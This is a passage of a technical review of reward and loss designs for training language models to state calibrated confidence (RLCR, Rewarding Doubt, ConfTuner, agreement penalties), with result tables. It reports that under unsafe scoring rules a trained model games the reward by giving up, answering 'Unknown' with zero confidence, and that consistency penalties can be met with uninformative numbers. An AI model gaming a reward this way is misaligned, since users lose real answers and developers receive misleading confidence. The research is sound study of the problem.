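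If the scoring rule is bounded, some correctness reward λ is large enough, but a particular λ may be too small. If the Brier penalty is doubled and λ stays at 1, the best expected reward is 2*p*² − *p*, which is negative whenever *p* is below 0.5. A model with a 30% chance of being right would earn −0.12 on average for an honest attempt and 0 for giving up.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general test. A proper reward is safe if a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one when confidence *c* is close to 0. RLCR passes because both answers earn 0 at *c* = 0. The doubled penalty fails because a right answer earns −1 there and a wrong one earns 0. An unbounded rule can also pass, such as one that gives *c* for a right answer and *c* + ln(1 − *c*) for a wrong one.

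Tan and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B with different rewards. The table shows the model's accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with some source paragraphs removed.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
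| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Under the two unsafe rewards, accuracy fell proportionally more on harder questions, where giving up increases the reward most. Late in training, some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, both rewards reduced accuracy to about zero.

An incentive to answer wrongly doesn't always have this effect. The doubled penalty hardly changed accuracy on another mathematics set. When Damani and colleagues used the log score on their own version of HotpotQA, accuracy was 59.5%, slightly below the 62.1% with the Brier penalty. But in a small guessing game that they designed to keep the model uncertain, the log score led it to give up on nearly every round.

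### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, removing none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs to make some questions much harder than others. They compared RLCR with the usual reward and with a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier that they trained to predict whether an answer was right.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on six new question sets | ECE on new sets |
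|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Usual reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Usual reward and classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point but greatly improved calibration. The new question sets, which included trivia, science and mathematics, are a harder test. On these, RLCR's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.21, less than half the error from training with the usual reward, but the model's stated confidence would still need recalibrating.

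Most of the gain came from the reward rather than from the written analysis. When the trained model skipped the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09, and it used fewer than half as many tokens. When the model with the usual reward wrote an analysis, its ECE was still 0.34.

The results varied with the subject and the model. After training on 15,000 mathematics problems, RLCR and the classifier both had an ECE of 0.10 on mathematics tests, but the classifier's AUROC was 0.78 and RLCR's was 0.67. Adding 500 written examples of uncertainty analysis before the reinforcement learning raised RLCR's AUROC to 0.78. It also cut accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%, partly because the model started putting arbitrary numbers in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt raised accuracy back to 49.8%. For Qwen3-8B, RLCR reduced the HotpotQA error only from 0.36 to 0.23.

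### Rewarding Doubt and ConfTuner

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses the log score but avoids encouraging deliberately wrong answers, because training treats the model's answer as fixed and rewards only the stated confidence *c*. The reward is ln *c* for a right answer and ln(1 − *c*) for a wrong one, with the value inside the logarithm kept at or above 0.001. If the probability *p* of a right answer is 0.7, the average reward is −0.61 for stating 0.70, −0.93 for 0.95 and −2.07 for 0.999.

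Training Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA lowered the ECE of its stated confidence from 0.346 to 0.023 and raised the AUROC from 0.586 to 0.859, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. Measuring confidence by agreement among ten samples gave an ECE of 0.113 and an AUROC of 0.821, so the trained model did better with a single answer. A classifier reading the model's activations had a slightly better ECE, 0.019, but a lower AUROC, 0.817.

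Transfer was mixed. After training, ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115 on medical exam questions but rose slightly on common-sense questions, from 0.282 to 0.293, although AUROC on the latter improved from 0.54 to 0.64. The method used a coarse scale of whole numbers from 0 to 10.

ConfTuner doesn't use reinforcement learning. At the confidence field, the model assigns a token probability to each number from 0 to 100. If *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability of writing *i*%, the loss is the average Brier penalty over everything the model might have written:

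$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} w_i \left(y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

Suppose the model would write 95 with probability 0.6, 90 with probability 0.3 and 50 with probability 0.1. The loss is 0.81 if the answer is wrong and 0.03 if it is right. Over many answers that are right with probability *p*, the expected loss is

$$p(1-p) + \sum_{i=0}^{100} w_i \left(\frac{i}{100} - p\right)^2$$

The model would minimize this loss by putting all its probability on the number nearest to *p*, but then the spread of possible numbers would no longer indicate how unsure the model was of its estimate. The calculation covers all the possible numbers at once, so training doesn't depend on which one the model writes. *Narrow Decision Models* makes the same case for direct scoring over reinforcement learning when the right label is known.

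Li and colleagues needed only 2,000 HotpotQA questions with one answer each to train a model with ConfTuner, and training took four minutes on four graphics processors. A run of Rewarding Doubt took seven days on one processor of the same type, though on different data. Li and colleagues compared ConfTuner with two earlier training methods, LACIE and SaySelf, and with averaging the confidence from three prompts.

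| Model | HotpotQA ECE before | After ConfTuner | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 | 0.041 | 0.295 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.677 | 0.103 | 0.554 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.631 | 0.421 | 0.540 |

Qwen's confidence was still far from calibrated after training. On four other question sets, Llama's average ECE fell from 0.23 to 0.13. The loss scores only the confidence, not the answers, but better confidence can raise a system's accuracy indirectly. When Li and colleagues sent Llama's least confident answers to GPT-4o for correction, the trained version ended up as much as 9.3% more accurate on HotpotQA for the same number of corrections.

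Someone who can't retrain a closed model could train a small model to rate the closed model's answers. Li and colleagues did this for GPT-4o, and the average expected calibration error (ECE) over five question sets fell from 0.164 for GPT-4o's own confidence to 0.097 for the small model's ratings.

### Rewarding confidence during the reasoning

RLCR scores confidence only at the end of the response, but two methods from 2026 also use confidence from the reasoning. *RL-ARC* (2026) trains with stated confidence from both the reasoning and the answer and, like RLCR, uses a Brier penalty. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) rewards a gap in confidence between promising and unpromising steps.

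One training method cuts a line of reasoning off at several points and has the model answer several times from each one. The share of correct answers estimates the chance of answering correctly from that point. A small network, called a probe, estimates the same chance from the model's activations there. The method then adds a margin to the reward, equal to the probe's average confidence at points where at least half the answers were correct minus its average at the other points. If those averages were 0.75 and 0.45, the margin would be 0.30.

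The margin isn't a proper scoring rule, since it is largest when confidence is 1 at every promising point and 0 everywhere else. Calibration has to come from the probe, which is trained separately with a log score.

On five mathematics tests, the margin method had an average accuracy of 61.8% and an ECE of 0.091, compared with 62.1% and 0.130 for the usual reward with a probe, and 61.0% and 0.189 for RLCR. The comparison with RLCR is not clean, because it compares a probe's output with a number the model wrote. RLCR was better calibrated on the easiest of the five tests, with an ECE of 0.065 against 0.133. On a multiple-choice science test, RLCR's accuracy was 17.3%, which is worse than guessing among four options, so something other than calibration had probably gone wrong.

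In a more informative comparison, which used a probe throughout, ECE on a competition mathematics test was 0.224 with a Brier penalty only at the end, 0.064 with a Brier penalty at the intermediate points, and 0.061 with the margin. Nearly all of that improvement came from scoring the intermediate points. The margin helped more on two other tests, lowering ECE from 0.100 to 0.068 and from 0.171 to 0.123.

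Wang and colleagues also varied the weight of the Brier penalty and found that better calibration generally came with somewhat lower accuracy. This doesn't refute the RLCR proof, because the proof applies to a model that has fully maximized its reward, and real training stops well short of that.

### Learning confidence from repeated answers

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* also uses a target confidence, but calculates one for each question. Gemma 3 4B answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, and the number of right answers set the target, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The paper calls this self-consistency, but it counts right answers rather than matching ones, so it needs an answer key, and ten identical wrong answers give a target of 5%.

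The preregistered plan limited training to questions on which the model's most common answer was right, to avoid training on wrong answers. This left 1,107 questions, nearly all with high confidence targets, so the model could fit them by writing 95% every time. AUROC on new questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509, accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%, and the plan's rules required stopping.

An exploratory second attempt used all 2,000 questions and raised the AUROC to 0.774. A control with the same targets shuffled among the questions stayed at 0.501, which is good evidence that the model had learned something from the targets and not just a new format. But the trained model stated either 5% or 95% on nearly every question. Its answers were right 22% of the time when it stated 5% and 77% of the time when it stated 95%. A recalibration map could correct these two values but not the drop in accuracy,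 which was almost as large as before.

The two values arose because the model had been either always right or always wrong on 85% of the training questions. Training a larger model, or using more questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time, might produce finer distinctions. The later success also needs to be repeated, since it involved one model and one training run and came after the planned analysis had failed.

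### One trained field leaves the others free

All of these methods train the model to state a single confidence in its answer. Suppose the buyer applies RLCR to the original supplier schema, and the model learns to answer "no" with a well-calibrated confidence of 0.97. The reward doesn't include the event probability, so the model might still give that as 0.20. The frequency and any confidence phrase could also contradict the 0.97 for the same reason.

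Some of the improvement from training on percentages may carry over to confidence expressed in words. After this training, ConfTuner's Llama model was better at ranking its answers as "high", "medium" or "low" confidence, with an average AUROC of 0.65 compared with 0.57 before. When it expressed doubt in its own words and GPT-4o converted those words to percentages, ECE was 0.148 compared with 0.191. Neither test checked whether a phrase and a number in the same record agreed.

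After training, a model can still state conflicting confidences in different answers to the same question. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers per question and added up the model's confidence in each distinct answer. The sums were close to 1 on HotpotQA but above 1 on unfamiliar kinds of question.

A developer could also train the event probability *r* directly, with the reward −(*r* − *z*)², where *z* is 1 if the delivery is late and 0 otherwise. This reward needs no correctness term, because the model can't improve its score by making the delivery late. If training were perfect and both fields used the same information, each would equal its true probability and they would agree. In practice each would have its own errors, and two fields can contradict each other even when each is calibrated, as in the earlier example of 100 orders.

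### What a reward for agreement would add

An agreement reward would penalize the gap directly. With *r* as the event probability, the penalty could be

$$\begin{cases} (c-r)^2 & \text{if the answer is "yes"} \\ (c-(1-r))^2 & \text{if the answer is "no"} \end{cases}$$

The penalty would be 0.85 for the "yes" record, which has 0.95 beside 0.03, and 0.0004 for the "no" record. Calculating the penalty doesn't require knowing whether the delivery was late, so a developer could train on orders that are still open. The betting profit that Andrews and Sarkar use to measure incoherence can also be calculated without knowing the outcome.

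But uninformative numbers also avoid the penalty, such as 0.5 in both fields every time, or 0.95 beside 0.05 with the answer always "no".

In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer factual questions, with an added penalty when the probabilities of a statement and its negation didn't sum to 1 or when two formats of one question got different probabilities. For the median statement-negation pair, the distance between the sum and 1 fell from 0.47 before training to about 0.006 after. However, two of the four runs became less accurate as they became more consistent, and they did no better than chance on questions that required chaining facts together. Some of their probabilities collapsed to 0.5, while others were extreme and consistent with each other but unrelated to the truth.

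Adding a Brier penalty on statements of known truth mostly solved the problem, because it penalizes the model for writing 0.5 every time. With this penalty, eight of ten runs met the preregistered standard for stability, and average accuracy on facts was 84.8%, compared with 83.2% for training without either penalty.

Both penalties were necessary. With neither penalty, the probabilities for two formats of the same question differed by 0.23 on average. The difference was 0.27 with the Brier penalty alone and 0.08 with both. The combination was less reliable for the 7B model, where one of four runs collapsed and another narrowly missed the standard. Dragonevskiy also found that the untrained 7B model was almost fully confident on most items, so its low incoherence scores partly reflected extreme answers.

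These experiments used token probabilities. Rewarding agreement between written fields in one record adds little, because the model can fill in one field by subtraction, and software can do that without training. The reward is more useful for answers from separate calls, but it needs to be combined with a score that compares the answers with real outcomes.
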